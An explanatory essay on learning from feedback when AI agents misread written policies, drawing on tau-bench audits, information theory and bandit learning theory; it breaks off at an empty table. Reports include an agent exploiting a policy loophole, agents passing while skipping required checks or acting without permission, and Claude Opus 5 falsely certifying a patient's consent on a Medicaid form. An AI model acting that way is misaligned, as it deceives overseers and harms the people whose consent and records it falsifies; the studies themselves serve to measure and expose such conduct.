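# Why pass/fail feedback is not enough for AI agents that misread written policies

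## Agents under written policies, and how they come to misread them

A tool-calling agent is a language model that can act as well as talk. The developer gives it functions, called tools, that look up or change records, such as fetching a customer's reservation, cancelling it or issuing a voucher. The model reads the customer's message, chooses a tool and its inputs, reads the result, and repeats this until the customer has no more requests. Companies use such agents for customer service and office work, and govern them mostly with policies written in ordinary prose, including refund rules, eligibility conditions and lists of forbidden actions. When an agent applies those policies in a way the company did not want, someone has to correct it. The simplest correction is to mark the finished job as a pass or a fail. Anyone who runs an agent has a practical interest in how much it can learn from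 that verdict alone, and how much more it learns when the developer also states what it should have done.

Much of the research uses tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test from June 2024. The agent gets a policy document, tools and a fictional database, and a second language model plays the customer from a script the agent cannot see. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a Google Cloud study, singles out a group of tasks from the airline part of the test. The simplest of them goes like this.

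A customer writes in, frustrated about a delayed flight. The customer is following a script that requires answering no if the agent asks about changing or canceling the trip. The script also forbids asking for compensation, so any offer has to come from the agent. The agent looks up the customer and the reservation, then checks its policy, which allows a certificate of $50 per passenger for a customer who complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel" the booking. This customer complains but wants to keep the booking, so a careful agent offers nothing. The answer key also includes a $50 certificate, so the agent fails the task.

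### Written policy, required policy and the gap between them

The written policy is the set of natural-language rules that the agent receives. The required policy is what the organisation actually wants done in each situation, whether or not the text covers it. Choi and colleagues make the difference exact with a definition from access control, the branch of computer security that deals with permissions. A state *s* is a snapshot of everything that bears on a decision, such as the database records and the conversation so far. An action *a* is one tool call with its values filled in. A policy is then a function that takes a state and an action and returns "permit" or "deny". Write *W* for the written policy and *R* for the required one. The policy gap is the set of pairs on which they disagree:

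Gap = { (*s*, *a*) : *W*(*s*, *a*) ≠ *R*(*s*, *a*) }

In the delay case, *s* is an eligible customer with a delayed flight who wants to keep the booking, and *a* is the $50 certificate. *W* returns "deny" and *R* returns "permit". They disagree in the same way for every other eligible customer who complains and keeps the booking, so a single wrong clause (one rule or condition that can be right or wrong on its own) adds many (*s*, *a*) pairs to the gap.

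Labeling actions as permitted or denied is not quite enough here. Under the answer key, the agent must send a certificate, but an agent that sends nothing has taken no forbidden action. The required policy therefore has to include what the agent must do as well as what it may do.

Conversely, the text can allow something the organisation never meant to allow. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 resolved an airline booking task through a loophole in the policy. The resolution was technically valid, but nobody had intended it.

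An agent misreads a policy when it acts on an interpretation that departs from the required policy, whether the fault lies in the text or in the agent. In an execution failure, the text states the rule correctly, but the agent breaks it or applies it badly. Both can happen in a harder version of the delay task, where the customer complains halfway through booking another flight, from San Francisco to New York, and claims three passengers when the record shows one. An agent that withholds the certificate has misread the policy. An agent that takes the customer's word and sends $150 has failed in execution, since the policy clearly sets the certificate at $50 per passenger and the agent could have found the true number with one lookup.

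"Misreading" is inaccurate for much of what it describes. In the delay case, the agent correctly understood a sentence that was itself wrong. Choi and colleagues call this an alignment failure: the agent follows its instructions exactly, but they do not match what the organisation wants. Alignment failures and true misreadings need opposite remedies. An agent that misapplies clear rules should follow the text more closely, but an agent working from a faulty clause gets worse, or at best no better, by doing so.

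### Three ways a clause goes wrong

To find such clauses, Choi and colleagues collected the tau-bench tasks consistently failed by four leading models of the time, two of Google's Gemini models and two of Anthropic's Claude models. They then compared the policy text with the answer key for each task. Consistent failure by four capable models suggests a problem outside the models, but it could also come from a weakness they share, so the team also inspected the cases by hand. They found three faulty clauses in the airline policy and one in the retail policy, and sorted the four into three kinds.

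**The agent takes a list of examples as complete.** Under the airline's travel insurance, a customer gets a "full refund if the user needs to cancel given health or weather reasons". Under the answer key, the agent should accept other reasons too. In one task, a customer has to cancel a trip to Boston because he lost his job, and does not know that he has insurance; the agent should notice the cover and cancel. Calling the clause ambiguous is generous, since it contains no "such as" and plenty of human clerks would read it as a limit. The study also does not quite settle which other reasons count. Its main text extends the cover to "legitimate unforeseen circumstances", while its appendix accepts any reason the customer states. A traveller who has changed his mind would get a refund under the second wording but perhaps not under the first.

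**A missing exception.** The retail policy lets a customer exchange a delivered item for "an available new item of the same product but of different product option", such as another size or colour. One customer, whose office chair arrived in pieces, first asks to return it, then decides he wants an identical replacement. Read literally, the rule forbids that exchange, but in the answer key the agent exchanges the chair for one with the same item number. The airline policy also lacks an exception. Passengers may not change their destination when they modify a booking, but in the answer key the agent changes one passenger's destination from LaGuardia to JFK, since both airports serve New York.

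The delay clause contains a **false dependency**. It makes compensation depend on the wish to change or cancel, but under the required policy the two are unrelated. Correcting this clause means removing a condition, whereas the insurance and exchange clauses need something added.

This evidence is limited, since the four clauses affect only ten of the 164 airline and retail tasks. Choi and colleagues argue that the same faults are common in natural-language specifications generally. That is plausible, but tau-bench alone cannot establish how common they are. The answer key also allows only one right outcome for each of the ten tasks, whereas Borkakoty and colleagues built return requests with several defensible outcomes.

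### A dispute over the answer key

Other researchers reviewed the same cases and sided with the policy's text. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon checked every airline and retail task by hand for *SABER* (2025) and published a corrected version of the benchmark. They deleted the $50 certificate from the delay task, on the grounds that the policy forbids compensation to a customer who keeps the flight. They also changed the office chair task so that the chair is exchanged for a different one instead of an identical one. They estimate that such errors and contradictions had capped agents' scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

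Others also concluded that the answer key contained errors. Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, drew on Amazon's audit when it released *𝜏³-Bench* in March 2026, and its changes included repairs to what it called "incorrect expected actions." Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard at Princeton University, lists a cleaned airline set on its *Benchmark* page that keeps 26 of the 50 original tasks. The reasons for dropping the rest include answer keys that call for issuing certificates when the required preconditions haven't been met.

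Choi and colleagues know about the audits and do not really dispute them. They agree that in ordinary benchmarking these are annotation errors that should be fixed. They keep the errors on purpose and treat the answer key as what a fictional airline wants, and nobody can ask the airline itself. The researchers therefore stipulated the policy gap in the delay story, and it is not evidence that real airlines write such clauses. The stipulation is reasonable for studying feedback because an agent in a real company also acts on a written text and is then told, by someone with authority, that the result was not what they wanted.

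The person or program doing the marking may also be wrong. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine other benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules, and found correct answers marked wrong. In one tax task, the form tells the taxpayer to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is zero or less. The subtraction gives 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090, so the entry should be zero, but the program that generated the answer key left out that step and carried the negative number forward. The key therefore shows a refund of $387 where the form yields a bill of $703, and a model that answers $703 fails. Restoring the step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. No organisation wants that $387 refund, so the agent has no hidden requirement to discover. An agent that trusted the "fail" would start to doubt a rule it had read correctly.

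### How an agent passes or fails a task

After the customer leaves, tau-bench compares the simulated database with the state that the expected actions would have produced. Some tasks also require the agent to have told the customer a particular figure, such as a total of $1,628 for a set of flights. The agent passes if everything matches and fails otherwise, with no partial credit. Tau-bench does not grade the conversation for style or reasoning. This is pass/fail feedback, meaning one binary signal per task on whether the outcome was acceptable. The missing certificate, the $150 certificate and a booking on the wrong flight all produce the same "fail".

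Actions that change the database therefore carry most of the risk. Cuadron and colleagues compared agents' traces (the records of their messages and tool calls on each task) with the expected sequence of actions. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each additional mismatch in the number of record-changing calls was associated with a 96% drop in the odds of success, compared with 19% for calls that only looked something up. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because lookups don't change the database.

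A single pass may be luck, since an agent can handle the same customer differently on two occasions. Tau-bench therefore reports pass^k, the probability that *k* independent attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent's chance of success on a task is *p*, its pass^k on that task is *p*^*k*, and the benchmark averages this over the tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of success on a task has a pass^4 of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Another measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, and the same agent's pass@4 is about 94%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but not a customer, who gets only one attempt.

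How much pass^k falls as *k* rises also helps show whether an agent fails at random or repeatedly on the same tasks. Suppose one agent has an even chance of passing each task, while another always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest. Both have a pass^1 of 50%, but at *k* = 4 the first falls to about 6% and the second stays at 50%. An agent that faithfully follows a faulty clause behaves like the second, since it fails every time on the tasks that the clause decides and does no worse on the others. Real agents mix the two patterns. On the cleaned airline set at Princeton HAL, two of the leading agents had similar pass rates, 83.1% and 78.5%, but scored 0.77 and 0.50 on a related measure of how consistently they reached the same outcome.

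### The ladder of feedback

A developer who has watched the agent fail the delay task can give it more information than the score provides. The possible messages can be ranked by how much information they give.

| Feedback | What the developer tells the agent |
|---|---|
| Verdict | You failed this task. |
| Location of the error | You failed, and the mistake was in how you handled the delay complaint. |
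| Required action | You failed. You should have sent this customer a $50 certificate. |
| Policy clarification | Compensation for a delay does not depend on whether the customer wants to change or cancel. |

Knowing where the error occurred narrows the search, but the agent still doesn't know how to correct it. It might conclude that it should have checked the delay more thoroughly or refused more politely. Required-action feedback, the third rung, identifies the right action for this customer but leaves the agent to work out the rule behind it. A policy clarification states the corrected rule, so the agent can apply it to future customers too.

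Choi and colleagues compared three of these levels of feedback, leaving out the location, and found that stating the required action helped far more than giving the verdict alone. Their examples show how easily one level blurs into the next. "Compensation should have been offered for this task" is about a single customer, while "Compensation should be offered regardless of modification intent", which they also give as a sample of developer feedback, is close to a new rule.

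The top rung takes the most work, because the developer has to find the faulty clause and rewrite it, and the rewrite can introduce new mistakes. The original delay policy includes business-class passengers among those eligible for a certificate. The full clarification that Choi and colleagues wrote to replace it requires silver or gold membership or travel insurance, and omits business-class passengers.

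## What one pass or fail reveals about which clause is wrong

A bare pass or fail is the easiest feedback for a developer to give, but information theory limits how much anyone can learn from it. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. One bit can identify one of two possibilities, two bits can identify one of four, and *n* bits can identify one of 2^*n*.

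When some possibilities are likelier than others, there is less to find out. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured the uncertainty about an unknown *X* by its entropy:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that *X* takes the value *x*. A verdict has only two possible values, so its entropy is at most 1 bit, which it reaches only when a pass and a fail are equally likely. The entropy is 0.47 bits for an agent that passes 90% of its tasks and 0.08 bits for one that passes 99%, so a developer learns little from a verdict that was easy to predict.

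Even that is only a ceiling, because the developer wants to know about the clauses and sees only the verdict. Mutual information measures how much one says about the other:

*I*(*C*; *V*) = *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C* | *V*) = *H*(*V*) − *H*(*V* | *C*)

*C* is the true explanation of the agent's trouble, *V* is the verdict, and *H*(*C* | *V*) is the average uncertainty about *C* that remains once *V* is known. The second form of the equation shows that a verdict provides no information about *C* if a fail is equally probable under every explanation. In that case, knowing the explanation would not help predict the verdict, so seeing the verdict does not help find the explanation.

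In the delay case, the agent sent the customer nothing and failed. The compensation clause may be wrong, or perhaps the agent should have moved the customer to another flight or passed the complaint to a human colleague. An agent that sends nothing fails under each of these explanations, so the failure supports them all equally. The developer knows that something is wrong but not which clause. A second fail from the same agent with the same customer would add no information, because it too is expected under every explanation.

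A pass can also reveal nothing about which clause is wrong. A delayed customer who complains and wants to cancel qualifies for $50 under both the written clause and the corrected one, so the agent passes either way, and testing it on a thousand such customers would not expose the faulty condition.

### Thirty-two candidates

An example shows how much a verdict and a stated action differ in the information they give. Its numbers are invented, because nobody has counted the plausible rewrites of an airline policy. Suppose eight clauses could bear on the delay case, exactly one of them is wrong, and the agent can think of four plausible rewrites for each. That makes 32 candidates. If all are equally likely, the agent needs log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information to identify the right one. The original failure can't narrow the list further, because the agent listed only candidates that explain it.

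Four of the 32 candidates call for the agent to have sent a $50 certificate. One completely removes the condition about changing or cancelling. Another removes it only for passengers with travel insurance, which this customer has, and a third removes it only for delays of several hours. The fourth changes a different clause, on goodwill payments to upset customers, and leaves the delay clause as it is. The other 28 call for something else, such as a larger sum or a free rebooking.

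Now the developer tells the agent that it should have sent this customer $50. That rules out 28 candidates and leaves four. The agent's uncertainty drops from 5 bits to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the developer's one sentence gave it 3 bits of information.

With verdicts alone, the agent has to experiment. Assume that it can replay the same customer as often as it likes, and that it acts on the candidates one by one in random order. The four that pass divide the 28 that fail into five stretches, which are equally long on average, so the agent can expect 28/5 = 5.6 failures before its first pass. The general formula for the position of the first success, with *K* successes among *N* candidates, is

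(*N* + 1) / (*K* + 1) = 33 / 5 = 6.6 attempts

At that point the agent knows that $50 was right, and it has the same four candidates left as an agent that got the answer from the developer. The remaining 2 bits have to come from other customers, such as one without insurance.

The one-bit limit holds on average, but a single lucky pass can provide more than one bit. An agent that tries the $50 certificate first has a 4 in 32 chance of passing. A pass would cut the list from 32 to four, which provides 3 bits, while a fail would cut it only to 28, which provides 0.19 bits. The average is ⅛ × 3 + ⅞ × 0.19, or about 0.54 bits. A pass provides more information when it is less likely, so very informative passes are rare.

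The figure of 6.6 attempts assumes an inefficient search. An agent that noticed which candidates call for the same action would try no action more than once. If the 32 candidates fell into eight actions with four candidates each, it would need (8 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 4.5 attempts on average. A capable language model also would not treat all the candidates as equally likely. It might suspect that a frustrated customer with a delayed flight should get some money. If it put half its confidence on the four certificate candidates, its first retry would give it a full bit of information. Verdicts help most when the agent has already narrowed the answer to two roughly equally likely options.

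The stated action still never does worse. Where a task has a single right outcome, anyone who knows the required action can work out the verdict on every other action, but knowing that one action failed does not reveal the right one. (Learning theorists have turned this difference into bounds on how fast a learner can improve.)

The retries are also the least realistic part of the example. A test bench can restore the database and bring the same customer back, but in deployment the customer has gone, and trying candidates would mean issuing real vouchers to see which one the company accepts. The next customer with a delayed flight may be uninsured or may want to cancel, in which case the verdict on the first customer's case does not carry over directly.

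### Three tests for eight clauses

Developers learn much more from pass/fail feedback when they choose the cases. The technique, called group testing, dates to 1943, when the economist Robert Dorfman proposed screening army recruits for syphilis by testing several blood samples mixed together. A negative result clears everyone in the mixture with a single test.

Clauses can take the place of blood samples. Label the eight clauses A to H, assume again that exactly one is faulty, and write three tasks that each touch four of them:

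| Task | Clauses it touches |
|---|---|
| 1 | E, F, G, H |
| 2 | C, D, G, H |
| 3 | B, D, F, H |

If tasks 1 and 3 fail and task 2 passes, the faulty clause is F, because only F appears in tasks 1 and 3 but not in 2. Each clause has its own pattern of results, and if all three tasks pass, the faulty clause is A. Each task halves the number of clauses that could be wrong, so each result gives one full bit of information, and three bits are enough to identify one clause among eight. Choosing between the four rewrites of that clause takes at least two more tests.

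Choi and colleagues write that a binary signal is insufficient to identify which clause is incorrect. This is true of a single failure but too strong for a well-designed series of tests, which can identify the clause, as the table shows.

But the design depends on conditions that real policies seldom meet, such as having only one wrong clause. Choi and colleagues found more than one in the airline policy. If three of the eight clauses were wrong, there would be 56 possible combinations, and log₂ 56 is 5.8, so even perfect tests would need at least six rounds. If any number of the eight could be wrong, there would be 256 possibilities and the developer would need eight tests, as many as checking the clauses one at a time.

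Finding the wrong clause also requires tasks that involve different combinations of clauses, and real requests do not always provide them. A cancellation might involve the rules on identifying the customer, eligibility and refunds at once. If two clauses always come up together, no series of pass/fail results can show which one the agent misread.

The agent may also pass a task that involves a faulty clause. The delay clause causes errors only when customers keep their booking, so the agent still passes a task in which the customer cancels. To write a test that exposes the fault, the developer needs some idea of what the fault is. Choi and colleagues wrote tasks that isolate single clauses, but only after finding the faults by hand.

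### What noise costs

So far the agent has carried out every reading without mistakes. Real agents also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the clause, such as a forgotten lookup or a wrong passenger count. An error in the answer key, like the one Xiao and Cai found in the tax task, would make even a perfect agent fail.

To see how this affects the count, suppose that an agent with the right reading passes 66% of the time and an agent with a wrong reading passes 1% of the time. Choi and colleagues' agent passed ordinary airline tasks at the first rate and tasks that isolate a faulty clause at the second. The rates are only illustrative here, because the two sets of tasks differ in more than how the agent reads the policy.

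Take an evenly split test, in which the agent is as likely to have the right reading as a wrong one. It then passes with probability (0.66 + 0.01)/2 = 0.335. Writing *h*(*p*) for the entropy of a verdict that is a pass with probability *p*, the information in the test is

*I* = *h*(0.335) − ½ [*h*(0.66) + *h*(0.01)] = 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42 bits

The subtracted half bit is the part of the verdict that comes from luck. Locating one clause among eight takes 3 bits, and at 0.42 bits per verdict, that means 7 or 8 tests instead of three. Picking out one of all 32 candidates would take about 12. These are minimums for the average case, and a practical procedure would need more.

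The agent also learns much more from a pass than from a fail. After a pass, the chance that its reading is right rises from 50% to 98.5%, because wrong readings almost never pass. After a fail, the chance that the reading is wrong rises only to 74%. An agent that drops a reading at the first failure would discard about a third of the right ones.

Repeating a test has some use when results are noisy. A right reading fails three times in a row about 4% of the time (0.34³), while a wrong one does so 97% of the time. Three straight fails therefore lower the chance that the reading is right from 50% to about 4%. The agent should then give up this reading, but the fails don't show which one should replace it.

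### Shapiro's debugger

Programmers faced the same problem long before language models. A failed test shows that a program has a bug but not where it is. Ehud Shapiro's *Algorithmic Program Diagnosis* (1982) gave a method for finding the bug with the help of an oracle, a person or other source that can supply the correct results. Shapiro developed the method further in a Yale doctoral thesis, which MIT Press published as *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983).

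The method works especially well for logic programs, which look a good deal like written policies. A logic program consists of clauses, each stating that a conclusion follows if certain conditions hold. A clause is false if there is a case in which all its conditions are true and its conclusion is not. When the program produces a wrong result, the debugger asks the oracle which of the intermediate conclusions behind it are wrong. It traces these back until it finds a wrong conclusion that rests entirely on right ones. The clause that produced that conclusion must be false.

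The travel insurance rule can serve as an example. Imagine it as a logic program, in an airline that wants to give refunds for unforeseen circumstances only. A traveller who has simply changed his mind gets a refund, and the airline objects. The program had reasoned that he stated a reason for cancelling, so his reason counts; he also has insurance, so the insurance covers the cancellation; and so the airline owes him a refund. The exchange between debugger and oracle would go like this:

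- Does the airline owe a refund? No.
- Does the insurance cover this cancellation? No.
- Does the traveller have insurance? Yes.
- Does his reason count? No.
- Did he state a reason? Yes.

The last two answers give the fault away. The clause "any stated reason counts" had a true condition and drew a false conclusion.

Each of the oracle's answers is a yes or a no, so it gives at most one bit. Shapiro's method can still narrow down an error much further than a pass/fail grader can, because the answers concern intermediate results and the debugger chooses the questions. One version, divide-and-query, asks about the result that splits the remaining computation most nearly in half. If every split were even, about ten questions would be enough for a computation of 1,000 steps. *Practical Declarative Debugging of Mercury Programs* (MacLarty, 2005) describes later debuggers that follow the same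 principle, using each answer to eliminate parts of the computation until only the source of the error remains.

Yes-or-no answers are not enough when the program fails to produce a result that it should have produced. There is no wrong conclusion to question, so the oracle has to supply the missing one. In the delay case, the agent never concluded that it should send a certificate, and a developer who says "you should have sent $50" acts as the oracle. A debugger could then check each condition of the compensation clause against that result. The customer is eligible and the flight was late, but the customer does not want to change or cancel. That last condition blocks the certificate, so it is the likely source of the error.

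Unlike a language model, a logic program keeps an exact record of which clause led to which conclusion. A language model's trace lists messages and tool calls, and any reasons the model writes down may differ from what determined its choice. Agent developers can use Shapiro's questions, but without that record, the answers aren't guaranteed to lead to the faulty clause.

### What a pass leaves open

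Group testing also relies on passes. When a task passes, the developer rules out every clause it touched, which is safe only if the agent passed because it applied those clauses correctly. In 2026 several teams reviewed successful runs to see how the agents had passed.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looked for required checks that agents had skipped. For example, an airline might let customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. A customer says he booked this morning, and the agent cancels without checking the booking date in the reservation. If he told the truth, the database ends up correct and the agent passes, even though the same behaviour would have broken the policy if he had lied.

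The IBM team used software that turns written rules into short programs, which check a tool call before it changes a record. They ran those programs on finished traces. Whenever a program needed a fact, such as the booking date, they searched the trace for an earlier lookup that had supplied it. If the agent had never looked up the fact but the outcome was still right, they counted the run as a near-miss. They tested six models, with 200 runs each, on the corrected airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues published. Near-misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed a record. That total includes failed runs, so the share among passes is higher. Agents most often skipped checking the new flight's status before a flight change. The researchers had added a dedicated tool for that lookup, although an ordinary flight search would also have counted.

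There is good reason to expect fewer false passes than this, because an agent that makes a change the policy forbids usually leaves the database wrong and fails anyway. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, checked airline runs against hand-written rules and found violations in only 10 of 189 passes by agents that ran without a safeguard. In a separate set of unguarded runs with gemma-4-26B, the count was 17 of 98. Yu's rules concern the calls that change records, so these results are evidence about forbidden changes and do not contradict the IBM result on skipped lookups.

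The final database is a poorer guide when the order of steps matters. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) examines telecom support, where the agent should identify the customer, diagnose the fault before trying to repair it, ask for consent and confirm at the end that the repair worked. Two of the researchers separately listed the checks the policy requires and their order, then reconciled their lists. An agent built on GPT 5.4 met 86% of the individual checks in its passing runs, but met all of them in only 35% of those runs.

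Studies that define violations more broadly find higher rates. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that 27% to 78% of successes on tau-bench, depending on the model and the domain, included a violation that the grader missed. GPT-5 judged the runs of three models on six points, including whether the agent described the policy and the customer's data accurately. The team, at the travel technology company Amadeus, then read all 131 flagged airline runs and confirmed about 94% of them. Only 24% to 35% of the violations in those runs were actions that broke the policy, and most of the others were misstatements. Misstatements can still be evidence of misreading. An agent that tells a customer the wrong rule and then does the right thing may well have misread the clause, but it passes because the grader checks only the action.

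*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) used a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and check traces against them. Of 58 traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule. This is the highest figure, but it means the least, because Claude's most common violation by far was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. A developer who wants to know whether the agent understands the refund policy can ignore that. The paper also reports agents skipping the required calculator and doing the sums in prose, which is a little more worrying.

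So the rate of false passes depends heavily on what a study counts. The noise calculation requires the rate at which an agent with a wrong reading of a clause passes a task that ought to expose it, and none of these studies measured that. If the 1% in that calculation is replaced with 17%, the top of the IBM range, the information in an evenly split test falls from 0.42 bits to 0.19, and finding one clause among eight takes at least 16 tests instead of 7 or 8.

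In *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), false passes were not accidents that evened out over repeated runs. The benchmark has 47 simulated cases based on the real work of patient advocates, who help people obtain care from insurers, clinics and suppliers. The agent has to reach the right outcome, and a fixed program also checks at every step whether it had the permission and the evidence to act. Fourteen models ran each case three times. In 921 of the 1,974 runs the agent reached every required outcome, but in 254 of those (28%) it broke the procedure on the way, most often by acting without a permission it needed. The share was 11% on the easiest cases and 45% on the hardest. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes most often, in 82% of its runs, but broke a rule in 36% of those successes.

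When a model missed a permission in a case, it missed one again in at least one of its other two runs 68% of the time. Not knowing the rule explains only part of this. Agents opened the guide on consent in 76% of runs, and models still made a permission error in an average of 29% of the runs in which they had read it, compared with 39% of the runs in which they had not. Many of these errors are therefore probably failures to apply the rule rather than failures to look it up, although a grader that looks only at the outcome would record neither kind.

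In one case, a patient wants a mobility scooter through Ohio's Medicaid programme. Sixteen runs achieved every required outcome, but in all of them the agent put a false authorisation from the patient on the consent form. In one, Claude Opus 5 ticked a box certifying that the patient had reviewed when the consent would end and how to revoke it, although it had never asked him. An agent that learned by saving its successful runs as examples would have saved all 16 runs, including the false consent forms.

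## How much faster an agent can learn when told the right action

Bits measure how much information a message carries on average. Learning theorists usually count how many mistakes a learner makes before it stops making them, which is closer to what a company cares about. In their simplest model, a learner sees a series of cases and picks one of *k* possible answers for each. For a customer-service agent, a case would be a customer's request and an answer would be an action, such as sending $50, offering a new flight or refusing.

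Under full information, the learner receives the correct answer after giving its own, while under bandit feedback it is told only whether its answer was right. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler sees only what the chosen machine paid, not what the others would have paid. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) gives the example of an advertiser who knows whether a user clicked on an advert but not which other advert would have worked.

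Daniely and Halbertal divided the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes under bandit feedback by the number the best possible learner makes under full information. For an agent, each of the learner's hypotheses would be one complete reading of the policy. If at least one hypothesis gets every case right, the ratio is at most 8*k* log *k*, where *k* is the number of possible actions. If none does, they count only the mistakes beyond those of the best hypothesis, and the ratio is at most about √*k*, ignoring logarithms. With eight actions, the first limit is about 133, which is much too pessimistic for most problems. But they also show that for some problems the ratio is at least (*k* − 1)/2, or 3.5 for eight actions.

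### Where the factor *k* comes from

If a company's decisions follow no rule, each kind of request has its own right action, and knowing one doesn't help an agent predict another. An agent told the right action after every error makes at most one mistake per kind of request. An agent told only "fail" rules out one action per mistake. With eight actions, it can make up to seven mistakes before it finds the right one, and it makes 3.5 on average if it tries them in random order. Over 100 kinds of request, that is about 350 mistakes, compared with at most 100 for the agent told the right action.

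Real policies have rules, so learning the right action in one case helps with others, but the factor between the two kinds of feedback remains. Suppose the agent keeps a list of the readings that fit all the feedback so far, and always takes the action that most of them recommend. When it errs and is told the right action, it can discard every reading that recommended anything else. The right action had no more support than the one the agent chose, so this removes at least half the list. When it is told only "fail", it can discard only the readings that recommended the failed action, and with eight actions these may be as few as one in eight. Starting from 32 readings, as in the earlier example, an agent told the right action makes at most 5 mistakes, while one told only "fail" may make up to 15.

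When a decision has only two possible answers, an agent told that its answer was wrong can infer the right one, so telling it the right action doesn't help it learn faster. Many policy decisions are like this, such as whether a customer is eligible for a refund. But the agent can only make this inference if it knows which of its decisions was wrong.

The ratio falls to √*k* when no reading of the policy is perfect, but only because the learner that is told the right action does worse. If a company decides similar cases inconsistently, one contradiction is no longer a good reason to discard a reading, so the learner has to compare how often each reading is right over many cases. Over *T* cases, its extra mistakes, beyond those of the best reading, grow roughly with √*T* if it is told the right action and with √(*kT*) if it is told only pass or fail. With eight actions, pass/fail feedback leads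 to about 2.8 times as many extra mistakes.

Two papers from 2024 tightened these limits. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) removed the logarithm from the first limit for learners that may choose at random among promising answers. Their mistakes grow by a factor at most proportional to *k*. For learners that never randomise, the factor is still proportional to *k* log *k* in some problems. The paper also shows that when feedback contradicts the best hypothesis, each contradiction can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* in the worst case, where an adversary picks each new case in response to the learner's answers. One error in the answer key can therefore make an agent fail many tasks.

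Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, found that the long-run price almost vanishes when the learner has few hypotheses. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra mistakes of the best learner come to the smaller of two numbers:

*N* + √*T* and √(*kT*)

*N* is the number of possible readings of the policy, and *T* is the number of customers. Even a fully informed learner has a loss of √*T*, and learning from pass/fail verdicts adds a one-time loss of *N*. With 32 readings and 10,000 customers, the total loss is about 132 with verdicts and 100 with full information.

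But the number of possible readings grows quickly with the number of clauses. If each of eight clauses could be right as written or need one of four rewrites, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 readings. The one-time penalty would then be worthwhile only after tens of billions of customers, and until then the full factor of √*k* still applies.

### When several answers are acceptable

Some requests have more than one acceptable outcome, as in the return requests that Borkakoty and colleagues built. If a developer says only that "$50 would have been right", the agent can't tell whether its own offer of a free rebooking was wrong. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) show in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* that when no hypothesis is perfect, a learner that is given one correct answer per case, but no verdict on its own answer, can keep making extra mistakes at a constant rate forever, even with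 only three hypotheses. Adding the verdict slows the growth in extra mistakes to roughly √*T*, where *T* is the number of cases. Required-action feedback therefore needs to include both the verdict on the agent's action and the correct action.

Pour and colleagues leave out pass/fail feedback on its own, which they call "very weak", because a learner may have to get the same case wrong many times when there are many possible answers.

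### Feedback in ordinary language

A developer can tell an agent much more than "fail" or "$50". *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) is a set of test problems for agents that learn from comments instead of scores. The problems range from recommending films to controlling a robot arm. Its classification, borrowed from education research, separates comments on current performance, explanations of past behaviour and suggestions for future behaviour. Explanations and suggestions can each be positive or negative, which makes five types. In the delay case, the five types might read as follows.

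| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Performance | You failed this task. |
| Explanation of a good action | You were right to look up the reservation. |
| Explanation of a bad action | You were wrong to offer this customer nothing. |
| Suggestion of what to do | Send a $50 certificate. |
| Suggestion of what to avoid | Do not offer a free rebooking. |

Cheng and colleagues pointed out that a capable language model with detailed enough instructions could judge its own success and learn from that without any comments, but that this would be inefficient. Three of them later helped to work out how inefficient. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that takes an action, receives a comment and never sees its score. The learner has a set of hypotheses, each a text complete enough to determine how good any action is and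 what feedback that action would receive. For a policy agent, one hypothesis could include "compensation does not depend on whether the customer wants to cancel."

The learner also has a verifier, which takes an action, the comment on it and a hypothesis. It returns zero if the hypothesis fits the comment and a penalty of up to one if it doesn't. A hypothesis that fits may still be false. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner bets on heads and hears "match", that rules out 0 but leaves both 0.1 and 0.5. If the bet loses, "miss" rules out none of the three, but "miss, and the coin seems tail-heavy" counts against 0.5.

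The paper introduces the transfer eluder dimension, which measures how hard a problem is under a given kind of feedback. An action is *independent* of the earlier ones if two hypotheses both fit the feedback on all the earlier actions but disagree about how good this one is. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it. (The full definition allows small disagreements, up to a tolerance.) Roughly, it is the number of times an action's result can surprise a learner that has used all the feedback so far. The older eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, uses rewards to decide both which hypotheses fit and whether they disagree. The new measure still uses rewards to decide whether hypotheses disagree, but it uses the comments to decide which ones fit.

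Xu and colleagues prove that the new dimension is no larger than the old one if comments distinguish hypotheses at least as well as rewards do. By this measure, learning from comments that include the verdict and other information is therefore no harder than learning from the verdict alone.

### Five steps with ten options each

The paper's main example is a hidden sequence of *L* steps, such as the steps of a mathematical argument. Each step has *S* options, only one of which is right, and an attempt succeeds only if every step is right. The table gives the scale of the dimension for four kinds of feedback, with order-of-magnitude values for five steps and ten options.

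| Feedback on an attempt | Scale | 5 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
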